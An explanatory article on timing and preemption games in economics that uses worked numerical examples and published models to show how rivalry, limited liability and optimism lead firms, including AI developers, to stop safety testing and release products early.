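# Timing games and the incentive to release technology before safety testing is complete

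## Choosing when to stop testing

A timing game is a game in which each player chooses when to move, and each player's payoff depends on when the others move. Since the early 1980s, economists have used these games to study when firms release new technology. A firm may hold back a product it could already sell so that it can look for faults. The testing period is the time it spends doing this. A longer testing period lets the firm find more faults, but it also gives a rival more time to reach the market first.

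The choice now matters a lot for developers of artificial intelligence (AI). OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have each published a safety framework that sets capability levels at which a model needs extra safeguards or must not be released. Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Oracle's Gambit* that these frameworks govern whether a company may deploy a model but do not model when it will release it. Companies do move their dates. In November 2026, Sellers (2026) reported in *Anthropic slams the brakes on AI development (again). Should we be worried?* that Anthropic had delayed training its next model and was asking for mandatory checks on AI.

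Even a firm with no rivals will stop testing before it has found every fault.

### One firm without a rival

Testing has diminishing returns. Testers find the easily triggered faults in the first weeks and spend later weeks looking for rarer ones. Each week of delay costs roughly the same in wages and lost sales, so eventually another week of testing costs more than it saves.

Suppose each month of delay costs a firm $5 million, and releasing its product untested would cost it an expected $100 million in harm, for example through a one-in-ten chance of a $1 billion accident. After t months of testing, the remaining expected harm is 100·e^(−0.5t) million dollars. The 0.5 is a hazard rate, which here means the monthly rate at which testing finds a particular fault, given that it has not found it yet. At this rate, an undiscovered fault has about a 39 per cent chance of being found in the next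 month, however long testing has already lasted. Each month of testing therefore removes the same fraction of the remaining expected harm, and so a smaller amount than the month before.

The firm's total cost is 5t + 100·e^(−0.5t). Delay adds to it at a rate of 5 a month, while testing removes harm at a rate of 50·e^(−0.5t) a month. The best date is the one at which the two rates are equal:

5 = 50·e^(−0.5t), so t = 2·ln(10) ≈ 4.6 months.

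| Months of testing | Cost of delay | Expected harm remaining | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | 10 | 36.8 | 46.8 |
| 3.2 | 16.1 | 20 | 36.1 |
| 4.6 | 23 | 10 | 33 |
| 6 | 30 | 5 | 35 |
| 8 | 40 | 1.8 | 41.8 |

The firm's best release date is 4.6 months. This is its stand-alone date, the date it would choose if no rival could release first. An expected harm of 10 remains at that date, and the firm is right to accept it.

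Software engineers have used this calculation since about 1980. Nagaraju and Fiondella, in *Online Optimal Release Time for Non-homogeneous Poisson Process Software Reliability Growth Model*, credit Goel and Okumoto with first formulating and solving it. Awasthi and Chaudhary (2009) restate a version in *Non Homogeneous Poisson Process Model based Optimal Modular Software Testing*. In that version, the average number of faults in a program is a, and testers find each fault at rate b. A repair costs c₁ before release and c₂ after it, and testing costs c₃ per unit of time, including any cost of late delivery. The best testing time is (1/b)·ln(ab(c₂ − c₁)/c₃), which has the same form as the example above. If ab(c₂ − c₁) is no larger than c₃, it is best not to test at all. The firm in the example would reach that point if delay cost it 50 a month.

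A real firm has to estimate a and b from the faults it finds. *When Should One Stop Testing Software?* (2016), a short account of a 1988 paper by Dalal and Mallows, applies their stopping rule to simulated data with 1,250 faults. In this example, a day of testing costs five times what the firm saves by finding one fault before release. Under the rule, testing ends after 82 days, with 989 faults found and an estimated 261 remaining.

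Estimates of the best release date can also be wrong, and in one worked case the error favoured early release. Nagaraju and Fiondella took a record of 397 software faults and re-estimated the best date as the data accumulated. The formula first indicated release at 30,500 time units, but in hindsight the cheapest date was 79,397. Releasing at that first signal would have cost about 21 per cent more than the minimum. Waiting until the signal had persisted for another 20 checks would have cut the excess to about 5 per cent. This result comes from a single data set and assumes that the program had no faults beyond the 397.

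### Complete testing

In everyday speech, testing is usually "complete" when a firm has finished a planned programme of tests. In the economic sense, it is complete when more testing would cost more than it saves. "Complete" cannot mean that no faults are left. Rinsaka and Dohi (2004) note in *Optimal Testing/Maintenance Design in a Software Development Project* that nobody can test every executable path through a general program, and that users' conditions may differ from those of the test.

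A release can easily be premature in one sense and not in the other. If the firm in the example planned six months of tests and released after 4.6, it stopped its programme early, but the remaining tests would have cost 7 and reduced expected harm by only 5. If it planned two months of tests and finished them all, the expected harm is still 37, and another month of testing would reduce it by 14 at a cost of 5. A report that a company cut its testing short, or completed it, is therefore weak evidence on whether it released too early.

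It also matters which step testing delays. An AI company decides separately whether to train a system (fit its parameters to data), use it internally, and release it to outsiders. The delay Sellers reported came at the training stage, before the company had a finished model to test. If a company tests a finished model for months while its own staff use it, only the release is delayed. The formula 100·e^(−0.5t) counts harm that begins at release, so it leaves out any harm the model might do before then.

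Release can also be gradual. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) describes a spectrum from staged access, through hosted services and downloadable parameters, to fully open systems. In a staged release, a developer gives access to only a few users, or blocks some functions, before general release. Landolt and colleagues model a form in which people who defend computer systems get access first, and the developer weighs their head start against the drawbacks of delaying general release. Because a staged release has several dates, a firm may be early on one and late on another.

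### Early release without a rival

Suppose the firm bears only half the harm its product does, instead of all of it as assumed so far, and the rest falls on people who are not compensated. Testing then saves the firm 25·e^(−0.5t) a month instead of 50·e^(−0.5t), so the firm stops testing after 2·ln(5), or 3.2 months. The expected harm at release is 20, twice what it was, although the firm's own share is still 10. A firm that bore a tenth of the harm would not test at all.

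One reason a firm may not pay in full is that its wealth is limited. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, showed that a party whose liability exceeds its assets treats the penalty as equal to its assets. Someone with $30,000 treats a $100,000 liability as if it were $30,000, and so may take too little care. Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan, in *Disappearing Defendants v. Judgment Proof Injurers*, distinguish this cap from a proportional reduction in liability and find that the two affect incentives differently. The firm that bears half the harm has a proportional reduction.

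In the earlier example, the firm faced a one-in-ten chance of an accident costing 1,000. If the firm has assets of 500, testing that makes the accident less likely still lowers its expected loss, and it stops at 3.2 months as before. Testing that would reduce the cost of the accident from 1,000 to 600 is worth nothing to the firm, because it would lose all 500 either way.

AI developers could cause far more harm than they can pay for. Insurers quoted in Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle* put the potential liabilities of the biggest companies at tens, if not hundreds, of billions of dollars. The reinsurer Munich Re offers up to $50 million of cover for errors by AI models. The largest developers could pay many claims from their own funds, the article adds, but a major incident could exhaust them. National Law Review's *Anthropic’s IPO Filing Raises Big Insurance Question*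 quotes the company's warning that the whole insurance industry may lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic incident. Eastland (2026), in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*, reported that the US administration had embraced legal liability as a way to enforce AI safety, but the law has not settled who will pay.

*Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, a preprint by Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), applies the argument directly to AI. It models a developer with no competitors that can try its system on a limited group before deciding on full release. The developer considers only the harm it would bear itself, while a social planner would consider harm to the whole population. When the risk is uncertain enough for the planner to be cautious, the developer initially gives more people access than the planner would. Later it releases some systems that the planner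 would withhold.

Their developer is also more optimistic than society about the risks, and optimism alone can lead a firm to stop testing early. If the firm in the running example bore all the harm but believed that the untested product would cause 50 rather than 100, it would again stop at 3.2 months. Making it liable for realised damage would not fully correct this, because an optimistic firm expects to pay little. Guerreiro and colleagues prove that such liability produces the socially best outcome when the developer and society share the same beliefs, but not when the developer is more optimistic.

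Releasing a product early can make sense. *Merchants of Vulnerabilities* (2024) reports a 2012 result by Jiang and colleagues that a firm that can keep testing after release may do well to release sooner, with more faults in the product, and still see fewer failures in use over the product's life. How far this applies to a dangerous product depends on whether the firm can repair faults before they do serious damage.

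### Adding a rival

In the next case, the firm again bears its full share of the harm and has accurate beliefs, but it faces a competitor that might release at any moment, with a hazard rate of 0.1 a month. If releasing first is always worth 50 more than releasing second, each month of waiting adds an expected loss of 0.1 × 50 = 5, which doubles the cost of delay to 10. The firm stops testing when 10 = 50·e^(−0.5t), which is again at 3.2 months.

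The release date alone does not show whether the firm avoided paying for part of the harm, underestimated it or feared a rival. Each cause needs a different remedy. Removing the competitor does not address uncompensated harm, and making firms pay for that harm would not affect this particular firm, which already pays for all the harm it causes. Telling the causes apart requires comparisons in which only one of them varies, such as between similar products under the same liability rules but with more or fewer competitors close behind.

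The calculation also treats the rival's hazard rate as fixed. In reality, the rival considers what the firm will do when choosing its own date, so this is a timing game. The leader releases first and the follower second. In most of these models, the firms' choices determine which one leads. Write L for the leader's payoff, F for the follower's and M for what each firm gets if they release together. All three depend on the date. Smirnov and Wait (2013), in *Innovation in a generalized timing game*, observe that once the leader has moved, the follower faces a one-firm problem again and picks its best remaining date. Both L and F are therefore functions of the leader's date alone. In their example of two phone makers, the first to launch may build up a loyal customer base, while the second may launch a better phone, possibly at lower cost.

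An equilibrium is a set of strategies from which no player gains by departing alone. Suppose both firms plan to release at 4.6 months, and leading is worth $20 million more than releasing together. A firm that releases three days earlier adds only about $14,000 to its combined cost of testing and delay, because that cost hardly changes near its minimum. The firm comes out nearly $20 million ahead, so the shared plan is not an equilibrium. It would be one if neither leading nor following were worth more than releasing together.

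The difference L − F is the first-mover advantage. When it is positive, each firm wants to release first, and the game becomes a race in which firms may pre-empt each other by releasing earlier than they otherwise would. When it is negative, there is a second-mover advantage, and each firm would rather the other went first, perhaps to learn from the leader's accidents. If firms also lose by waiting, the result is a war of attrition. In the running example, waiting causes a net loss only after 4.6 months, because until then testing removes more harm than the firm loses through delay.

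The sign of L − F can change over time for the same pair of firms. *Quick or Persistent?* (Steg and Thijssen, 2015) models two firms that earn nothing while they share a market, and either can pay to move to a new one. If the new market is worth more after the cost of moving, L exceeds F and both firms rush to leave. If the old market is worth more to a firm that has it to itself, F exceeds L and each firm waits for the other to leave. The values of the two markets change randomly, and in many of the paper's simulations both firms waited for a time before eventually racing to leave.

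## Racing to release first

How early a firm releases in a race to be first depends on whether its rival can respond by changing its own release date. Two models from the 1980s make different assumptions about this and reach different results.

Both models concern firms that adopt a new technology. Adoption gets cheaper with time, but a firm that waits loses the extra profit the technology would have brought. A firm with a finished product to test faces a similar trade-off, except that waiting lowers the expected harm from release instead of the purchase price. The reasoning also applies to release dates as long as waiting has such a benefit and a rival can take business in the meantime.

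### Dates fixed in advance

Reinganum (1981), in *On the diffusion of new technology*, considered two identical firms that learn of a cost-saving innovation. As Hoppe (2002), in *The Timing of New Technology Adoption*, sets out the model, each firm earns profit at a rate Π₀ before anyone adopts. The first to adopt earns Π_L while it is alone, and its rival earns Π_F in the meantime. Once both have adopted, each earns Π₂. The model assumes that

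Π_L > Π₂ > Π₀ > Π_F and Π_L − Π₀ > Π₂ − Π_F.

When one firm adopts the technology, it takes business from the other, and adopting first adds more to a firm's profit than adopting second. Both firms choose their adoption dates at the start and cannot change them.

Each firm adopts when the adoption cost it would save by waiting another moment equals the profit it would lose. The leader loses Π_L − Π₀ by waiting and the follower loses the smaller amount Π₂ − Π_F, so the follower waits longer. Identical firms therefore adopt at different dates, and the leader earns more. Reinganum (1981) found the same staggered pattern among many firms, even in the limit of infinitely many, in a companion paper, *Market structure and the diffusion of new technology*.

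In *Clustering in N-Player Preemption Games*, Argenziano and Schmidt-Dengler (2014) give a numerical example of a slightly simpler case. A firm earns nothing before it invests, 440 per period while it is the only investor, and 300 per period once both have invested. The interest rate is 0.1 per period, and investing at date t costs 20,000·e^(−0.34t) in present value. A firm that expects to earn π per period does best to invest at date t = ln(6,800/π)/0.24, which is 11.4 for a profit of 440 and 13.0 for a profit of 300. If the firms commit to these two dates, the leader earns 611 and the follower 577.

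The follower would earn less if it committed to a date just before 11.4 instead. Its rival would still invest at 11.4, so the firm would have the market to itself for only an instant and would earn about 545.

### Undercutting

Fudenberg and Tirole (1985), in *Preemption and Rent Equalization in the Adoption of New Technology*, dropped the assumption that firms commit to their plans. In their model, each firm immediately sees whether the other has moved and can revise its plan. The argument below uses the same numbers as before.

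1. Firm A plans to invest at 11.4 and expects firm B to follow at 13.0.
2. B invests at 11.3 instead. A is now second, and the best date for a second firm is 13.0, so A postpones. B has the market to itself for 1.7 periods and earns nearly 611 instead of 577.
3. A foresees this and plans to invest at 11.2. B then does better at 11.1, and so on. Each step back makes the investment dearer, so the leader's payoff falls.
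4. At about 10.1 the leader's payoff has fallen to 577, the same as the follower's. At any earlier date a firm would rather follow, so the undercutting stops.

Economists call this result rent equalisation, where a rent is the extra profit from holding a favourable position. The leader's advantage of 34 under commitment is lost because it now invests too early. Neither firm is better off than a follower, and chance decides which of them leads.

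The two models differ in how the firm that loses the lead behaves. Under commitment, it keeps its planned date, so a rival gains little by moving just ahead of it. When it is free to reconsider, it waits and leaves the market to the leader for a while.

The last step has a technical difficulty. A firm will invest at date 10.1 only if it would lose the lead by waiting, but if both firms invest then, each gets its worst outcome. Steg (2016), in *On Preemption in Discrete and Continuous Time*, checked the result by letting firms move only at separate moments and then shrinking the gaps between them. If neither firm has moved by some date after 10.1, each moves with a probability that approaches (L − F)/(L − M), where L, F and M are the payoffs from leading, following and moving together. At that probability, each firm's average payoff equals the follower's payoff. The probability is zero at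 the date when L equals F, so the risk that both move at once vanishes there, and each firm leads half the time. Steg also found equilibria in which the firms take turns having the chance to move first. The outcome then depends on how the moments are spaced and which firm has the first turn.

### Joint late release

Fudenberg and Tirole's second, less well-known result is that if the gain from pre-emption is small enough, there is also an equilibrium in which both firms wait and adopt together at a late date. Steg states that this equilibrium requires joint adoption at the late date to pay at least as much as leading at any earlier date.

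Firms can sustain waiting together when they have something to protect, such as sales of an existing product that the first adoption would damage. Argenziano and Schmidt-Dengler rule this out by assuming that a firm's profit before it invests does not depend on its rival. *Preemptive Investment under Uncertainty* (Steg, 2015) plots two versions of the model that show the difference. In one, firms earn nothing before they adopt. With the paper's values, adopting first is worth up to 0.36, while adopting together at the best date is worth only 0.28. In the other, each firm earns a little until the first adoption, and the leader's profit is lower. Adopting first is then worth up to 0.41 and adopting together up to 0.42, so waiting together is just sustainable.

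### The testing example with two firms

Suppose two firms each face the total cost from the running example, C(t) = 5t + 100·e^(−0.5t) million dollars, which reaches its minimum of $33 million at 4.6 months. Before subtracting C, the first firm to release earns $95 million and the second earns $60 million. If they release together, each earns $80 million. These numbers are illustrative.

A firm that comes second has nothing left to race for, so it tests until 4.6 months and earns 60 − 33 = 27. Undercutting continues until leading pays the same:

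95 − C(t) = 27, so 5t + 100·e^(−0.5t) = 68 and t ≈ 0.91 months.

The leader therefore releases after about four weeks. The expected harm remaining in its product is 63, compared with 10 at the stand-alone date. Both firms earn 27, although each would have earned 80 − 33 = 47 if both had released at 4.6 months.

Whether they can do so depends on how fast a rival can respond. Suppose a rival can release immediately after the first firm does, and that this counts as a tie. The rival earns 80 − C(t) if it responds immediately and 27 if it keeps testing, so it keeps testing only if C(t) is at least 53, which is true up to about 1.6 months. A firm that releases just before then earns 95 − 53 = 42. If it releases later, its rival matches it and they tie before 4.6 months, when C(t) is higher, so each earns less than 47. Neither firm gains by deviating, so joint late release is an equilibrium.

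If the first prize is 110, a firm that releases just before the joint date of 1.6 months earns 110 − 53 = 57. That is more than the 47 it would earn by releasing jointly, so the firms cannot keep to the joint date. Competition to release first moves the leader's date earlier until 110 − C(t) = 27, or C(t) = 83, which gives t ≈ 0.42 months. Both firms still earn 27, so the larger prize only makes the leader release earlier.

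| First release (months) | Cost C | Rival's best reply | First firm earns, prize 95 | First firm earns, prize 110 | Rival earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | Test until 4.6 | −5 | 10 | 27 |
| 0.42 | 83 | Test until 4.6 | 12 | 27 | 27 |
| 0.91 | 68 | Test until 4.6 | 27 | 42 | 27 |
| Just before 1.6 | 53 | Test until 4.6 | 42 | 57 | 27 |
| 2.9 | 38 | Release at once | 42 | 42 | 42 |
| 4.6 | 33 | Release at once | 47 | 47 | 47 |

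In this example the testing costs cancel out of the comparison. Joint late release holds if the first and second prizes add up to no more than two tied prizes, which total 160. It therefore holds with a first prize of 95, where the sum is 155, but not with a first prize of 110, where the sum is 170. The highest first prize at which it holds is 100.

The firms may still race when the first prize is 95. Early release at 0.91 months remains an equilibrium, because a firm that expects its rival to race does no better by holding back. Joint release at any date from about 2.9 to 4.6 months is also an equilibrium. Fudenberg and Tirole argued that firms would most reasonably settle on an equilibrium that is better for all of them, which here is joint release at 4.6 months. Settling on that date requires each firm to trust that the other has reasoned the same way.

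It also requires each firm to respond quickly if the other releases early. If a three-day lead were enough to win the full 95 and leave the rival with 60, each firm would again gain by releasing just before the agreed date. A rival can respond at once only if it has a finished product, sees the release and can launch without preparation. If a short lead wins only a few days' extra sales, a slower response may be enough.

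### More than two firms

Fudenberg and Tirole warned that rent equalisation need not hold with more than two firms. Argenziano and Schmidt-Dengler show that it holds for any number of firms, but their result depends on the assumption that a firm's profit before it invests does not depend on its rivals. Their main finding is that adding a third firm can cause the first two to invest at the same time.

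The reason is the race for second place. Suppose a third firm joins the earlier example, and each firm earns 150 per period once all three have invested. The second firm to invest now earns 300 per period until the last one invests at 15.9. Competition for these earnings brings the second investment forward from 13.0 to about 11.0. To have the market to itself, a firm would have to invest even earlier, at a higher cost, and would earn 440 instead of 300 for only a short time. No firm finds this worthwhile, so two firms invest together at about 11.0.

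With two firms, the first investment comes at 10.1. Adding a competitor delays it by almost a full period, although the second investment comes much sooner. The number of competitors is therefore a poor guide to how early the first release will come.

The cluster breaks up if second place becomes less valuable. If two investors earn 240 each instead of 300, the second investment moves to about 12.4, and the first moves back to about 10.5. In general, firms move together when the profits of successive places are close enough, even without learning from each other or making an agreement. A cluster of releases can thus look like imitation when each firm is only responding to competition for the later places.

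### Unequal firms

If one firm gains more from leading than the other, it need not release as early as its own break-even date. Suppose the first prize is 110 for firm A and 95 for firm B, with the other prizes as before. B does not want to lead before 0.91 months, so A can release just before then and earn about 42, while B earns 27. In Steg's 2015 model, too, the weaker firm determines the date at which both firms have a first-mover advantage. The stronger firm therefore keeps part of its rent, and it releases later when its rival is weaker.

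In *Blocking entry in a timing game with asymmetric players*, Smirnov and Wait (2018) model firms that can launch with the technology available now or wait for a better one, so the payoff from leading can rise, fall and rise again. A firm that wants to wait but expects its rival to pre-empt it may launch the inferior technology even earlier than the rival would have, to block the rival's entry. The product then reaches the market too soon and in a worse form, and sometimes the less suitable firm leads. Smirnov and Wait also find that a subsidy or tax break can move the launch date in either direction when firms differ, whereas its effect is clear when they are identical.

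Firms may also release one generation of a product after another. *Preemptive Adoptions of an Emerging Technology* (1994) models such repeated adoptions. When the firms compete on price, one of them makes every adoption, but it adopts so early to stay ahead that the present value of its profits is zero. This result does not necessarily hold in other markets, such as those where firms compete by choosing how much to produce.

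### A firm that is already ahead

So far both firms have had a product ready to release. If they are still developing it, a lead can end the race instead of intensifying it. Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues modelled two firms working towards the same patent in *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races*. A firm's chance of making the discovery at any moment rises with its accumulated experience, and the market is too small for both firms to profit if they both stay in the race until the end.

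Under these conditions, even a tiny head start can drive the other firm out. If both keep going, the leader is the first to have enough experience for continuing to be profitable despite the competition. From then on it will certainly stay, and the follower, which would still lose money, must leave. Both firms can foresee this, so the follower has no reason to spend money until then and drops out at the beginning. The follower might have made the discovery first by luck, but that chance is not enough to keep it in the race unless it also has some prospect of becoming the favourite.

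Fudenberg and colleagues call this change of places leapfrogging. It can happen when the work has two stages. A firm that is behind in the first stage may still complete it first by luck, and its chance of winning the patent then jumps above its rival's. Leapfrogging can also happen when firms learn of each other's progress only after a delay, which gives the follower time to catch up before the leader can react. In either case, firms may compete hard while they are nearly level, and one drops out after falling far enough behind.

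The size of a firm's lead matters less to its testing decision than whether a rival can still overtake it. A leader whose rivals have given up can test for as long as it would if it had no competitors. The same lead gives much less protection if a single breakthrough could put a rival in front.

### Uncertain market value

Uncertainty about the market gives a firm another reason to wait, since demand may fall after it has spent money it cannot recover. In *Strategic Delay in a Real Options Model of R&D Competition* (working paper 2000, journal article 2002), Weeds asked whether competition removes this reason. In the model, two firms can each pay a fixed cost to begin research towards the same patent, whose value rises and falls at random. Once a firm has begun, it makes the discovery at a constant hazard rate.

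A single firm would wait to start research until the patent was worth more than it needed to be to break even. Weeds finds that two firms race if leading would at some point be worth more than waiting to start together at the best time for both. One firm then starts when the patent reaches the value at which leading and following are worth the same. Otherwise the firms may either race or wait and start together, later than a single firm would. When they wait, each holds back because starting would set off the patent race. Weeds compares them to long-distance runners who stay in a pack until someone breaks away near the end.

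The amount of uncertainty about a patent's value can determine whether firms must race or can also wait together. With an interest rate of 5 per cent, a discovery hazard rate of 0.2 a year and no trend in the patent's value, Weeds's formulas imply that the firms must race if the value has a volatility of 20 per cent a year. At 100 per cent, which is extreme, they can also wait together until the patent is worth about 27 times the cost of research, while a single firm would start at about 15 times the cost.

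The two firms would do better than this if they planned together, with one beginning earlier and the other later. Weeds's firms are deciding when to start research, not when to release a finished product. The model shows that rivalry can lengthen a delay, but the firms do not spend the extra time on testing.

### Leaders chosen by play and leaders given in advance

These models are easy to confuse with the Stackelberg model, a standard account of competition in which a predetermined firm moves first and the other responds. In Fudenberg and Tirole's model, either firm could move first, and their competition to do so brings the date forward.

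In the running example, suppose that the first prize is 110 and the rules forbid firm B to release before firm A. A would release just before 1.6 months and earn 57, because after that date B would follow immediately. When either firm may go first, the leader releases at 0.42 months and earns only 27. If the first prize is 95 and B still may not go first, A would do best to wait until 4.6 months, when B would release at the same time.

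If a regulator fixed the order in which firms release, they would have no reason to pre-empt each other, even if the regulator set no dates. Without a fixed order, a rival could still pre-empt the firm that is ahead, unless the rival is unable to overtake it.

### Predictions that can be tested

Removing a close rival should delay the first move. Hoppe's survey reports a test of this by Genesove, who studied when American daily newspapers bought offset presses between 1964 and 1967. In markets where one of two newspapers had closed, the survivor was less likely to adopt the new press. But Karshenas and Stoneman found little sign that the number or order of earlier adopters affected when British firms adopted computer-controlled machine tools. Firm size and expectations about prices mattered more. The effect of rivalry seems to depend on the industry, and neither study measured how thoroughly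 firms had tested what they adopted.

Firms should also have the strongest incentive to pre-empt rivals where early entry can change who ends up in the market. Smirnov and Wait cite a study of American drive-in cinemas by Gil and colleagues, which found that this incentive was greatest in middle-sized markets. In very small or very large markets, early entry made little difference to the final number of firms.

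Under rent equalisation, similar firms should earn about the same on average whether they lead or follow, after subtracting the cost of moving early. If leaders consistently earn more, they either could commit to their release dates or had an advantage from the start. This comparison has to include leaders that failed. Golder and Tellis, whose work Hoppe also reviews, included them in a study of 50 markets and found that almost half of the pioneers had not survived.

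The models also predict sudden changes in release timing. In the running example, raising the first prize from just below 100 to just above it can move the first release from 4.6 months to about 0.7 months. A small increase in the value of leading could therefore have no visible effect in one industry but end a long testing period in another.

The sharpest prediction about testing is that the second firm's response depends on when its rival released. If the rival released very early, the second firm should keep testing until its own stand-alone date, because hurrying can no longer make it first. If both firms had been waiting for a joint late date and one released shortly before it, the other should release immediately. A researcher who knew when each firm's product was ready could distinguish these cases by how long the second firm kept testing after the first release.

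## Rivals who cannot see each other's progress

In an open race, each firm knows that its rival has a product ready and can work out how early the rival would be willing to release it. When firms develop products in secret, they lack this information about each other. A rival may be weeks from release, a year behind or not working on the product at all, and a firm usually finds out only when the rival releases.

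### The stopping rule

The firm should test until the gain from a little more testing equals the hazard rate of the rival's release, multiplied by what the firm would lose by coming second. Write W for the first prize, F for the value of following, h for the hazard rate and C(t) for the combined cost of delay and remaining harm after t months of testing. The rule is

−C′(t) = h·[W − C(t) − F],

where −C′(t) is the rate at which the combined cost falls as testing continues.

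In the running example W is 95 and F is 27. Suppose that the second firm to release gets the second prize of 60 however quickly it responds, so that it can never claim a tie. The rule becomes

50·e^(−0.5t) − 5 = h·(68 − 5t − 100·e^(−0.5t)).

| Hazard rate of rival's release (per month) | Release date (months) | Expected harm remaining | Firm's expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.6 | 10 | 62 |
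| 0.1 | 3.6 | 17 | 50 |
| 0.2 | 3.0 | 22 | 44 |
| 0.5 | 2.2 | 33 | 35 |
| 1 | 1.7 | 43 | 30 |
| 5 | 1.1 | 58 | 27 |
| Without limit | 0.91 | 63 | 27 |

A rate of 0.2 a month means an 18 per cent chance that the rival releases within the next month, and a rate of 1 means a 63 per cent chance. Even the lower rate shortens the testing period by about a third. As the rate grows without limit, the release date approaches that of the open race, 0.91 months, but never falls below it, because a firm with a less tested product would rather follow than lead.

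The value of second place matters as much as the rival's speed. If the second prize were 80 instead of 60, following would be worth 47. The firm would then test for 3.7 months instead of 3.0 at a hazard rate of 0.2, and for at least 1.9 months however fast the rival was.

Releasing second may even be more profitable. Dutta, Lach and Rustichini (1995), in *Better Late than Early*, model two firms that each improve a new product until they release it. They find equilibria in which one firm enters early with a low-quality product, while the other keeps developing, enters later with a better product and earns more. For the later firm, the right-hand side of the stopping rule is negative, so the threat of a rival's release gives it no reason to hurry.

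### Where the hazard rate comes from

The table takes the hazard rate as given, but in equilibrium it comes from the rival's own choice of testing period.

In *Researcher's Dilemma*, Bobtcheff, Bolte and Mariotti (2015) work out the equilibrium for two competing researchers, though they also have in mind software companies looking for bugs and drug companies running trials. Each player has a breakthrough at a random moment that the other cannot observe, then decides how long to let the idea mature before disclosing it. A player who discloses first after a delay of m receives a payoff of L(m), which starts at zero and rises until the stand-alone delay, the delay a player would choose without a rival. The player who discloses second gets nothing.

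In the simplest case, breakthroughs arrive at a constant rate λ. If the rival always waits the same time after a breakthrough before disclosing it, its disclosures also arrive at rate λ, only later. The hazard rate is therefore λ, however long the rival waits. Each player waits until L′(m) = λ·L(m), which is the stopping rule with F equal to zero.

The same reasoning applies to the running example. If each firm obtains a releasable product at a moment its rival cannot see, with a hazard rate of 0.2 a month, each tests for 3.0 months and neither gains by changing its plan.

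In the paper's equilibrium, players always let their ideas mature for some time, but never longer than they would without a rival. If both knew they had made their breakthroughs at the same moment, they would not wait at all.

Each additional hidden rival adds to the hazard rate. Five rivals with a rate of 0.2 each give a combined rate of 1, which cuts the testing period from 3.0 to 1.7 months if coming second is still worth 27. In the open race, by contrast, a third firm can delay the first release. A rising breakthrough rate has a similar effect to adding hidden rivals, so each new idea gets less time to mature as a field becomes more productive.

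Bobtcheff and colleagues compare two unequal rivals, a "hare" who has frequent breakthroughs and a slower "tortoise". The hare lets its ideas mature for longer because its rival is slow. The tortoise faces a fast rival, so it hurries and releases less finished work, and it hurries more if the hare gets faster.

Some evidence fits this pattern. Bobtcheff and colleagues cite Borjas and Doran's study of American mathematicians after Soviet mathematicians began arriving in large numbers in 1992. The Americans whose research overlapped most with the newcomers' published less, and their papers attracted fewer citations. A shortage of journal space could explain the smaller number of papers. The drop in citations is what one would expect if the Americans were rushing, but it is only indirect evidence of how long they let their ideas mature.

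Players may also differ in how much they gain by waiting. If one player's payoff grows faster as its idea matures, that player waits longer, and its rival can then wait longer too, at least if the rival has its breakthrough early. By the same logic, a rule that gave one firm a stronger reason to test could also lead a competitor that the rule did not cover to test longer.

### Progress that is hidden and uneven

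A firm may not know how much its product will improve in the next month. *Preemption Games with Private Information* (Hopenhayn and Squintani, 2011) models a race in which the value of each firm's innovation jumps by random amounts at random times. Each firm sees only its own jumps, pays a running cost to stay in the race, and can end the race at any moment by patenting what it has.

They find an equilibrium in which a firm patents as soon as its innovation is worth more than a certain threshold, and this threshold falls over time. At the start, the rival has made no progress and is unlikely to patent soon. If it still has not patented later, after it has had time to accumulate improvements, its innovation must be below the threshold, but is increasingly likely to be just below. In the long run, each firm acts as if the rival's next improvement, however small, will end the race.

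Suppose improvements come once a year on average, and each adds an exponentially distributed amount with a mean of $10 million. Research costs $7 million a year, the interest rate is 10 per cent and the loser gets nothing. A firm without a rival would continue until its innovation was worth $30 million. With a rival, the paper's equations lower that threshold to about $3.8 million at the start and about $2.7 million after a long wait. Most firms would therefore stop at their first improvement.

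In this model, the expected time until one firm patents is still longer when the firms cannot see each other's progress. A firm that sees its rival approaching the threshold becomes willing to stop sooner, which makes the rival willing to stop sooner still. This effect is weaker when progress is hidden, because neither firm can tell how close the other is.

The firms nevertheless stop too early for their own good. Hopenhayn and Squintani compare them with a team that pools its information and shares the proceeds. Late in the race, the competing firms stop at values where the team would continue. They do so throughout the race if the loser's payoff does not depend on how good the winner's innovation is.

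Cheaper research raises the threshold for launching, so firms wait longer, while a cheaper launch lowers it. In an extension to market entry, the same reasoning implies that firms enter sooner if entry is subsidized and later if the preparatory work is. If testing counts as preparatory work, subsidizing part of it should delay releases.

Hopenhayn and Squintani suggest that leaks may help explain why American firms began to patent faster in the mid-1980s, when industrial espionage was also growing. They also offer other explanations, including a change in the law that favoured patents. The shared timing is weak evidence that espionage caused the faster patenting.

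### Doubts about whether the rival can lead

A firm may also be unsure whether its rival can release first. *Reputations in the adoption of a new technology* (Hendricks, 1992) adds this uncertainty to Fudenberg and Tirole's model. Each firm is either an innovator, which can lead or follow, or an imitator, which can adopt a technology only after another firm has. A firm knows its own type but not its rival's, and it sees any adoption immediately.

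A small doubt about whether a rival is an innovator or an imitator is enough to prevent the full loss of rents. Suppose innovator A were certain to adopt on the date when leading becomes as profitable as following. If A did nothing on that date, B would conclude that A was an imitator, feel safe, and wait for the best date to lead. But this gives A a reason not to adopt on the early date, even though it is an innovator.

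In the equilibrium, each innovator waits for a time and then adopts at a random moment, no later than the best date for leading. The longer neither adopts, the more each looks to the other like an imitator.

How long this doubt delays release depends on what happens to the follower's payoff. In the running example, following is worth 27 at any date. If each firm thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that its rival cannot lead, neither releases before about 1.05 months, compared with 0.91 without the doubt. If both can lead, the first release comes after about 1.15 months on average. Each firm expects to earn 30.5 instead of 27. That gain of 3.5 is only a tenth of the 35 it would gain if it could lead at the best date.

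*Recurrent Preemption Games* (Matsushima, 2020) describes a race in which the loser gets nothing and the winner's payoff rises steadily until a final date. If each firm thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that its rival is absent, neither releases during the first tenth of the available time. As that chance falls to zero, firms release immediately, and as it approaches 100 per cent, they wait until the technology is mature.

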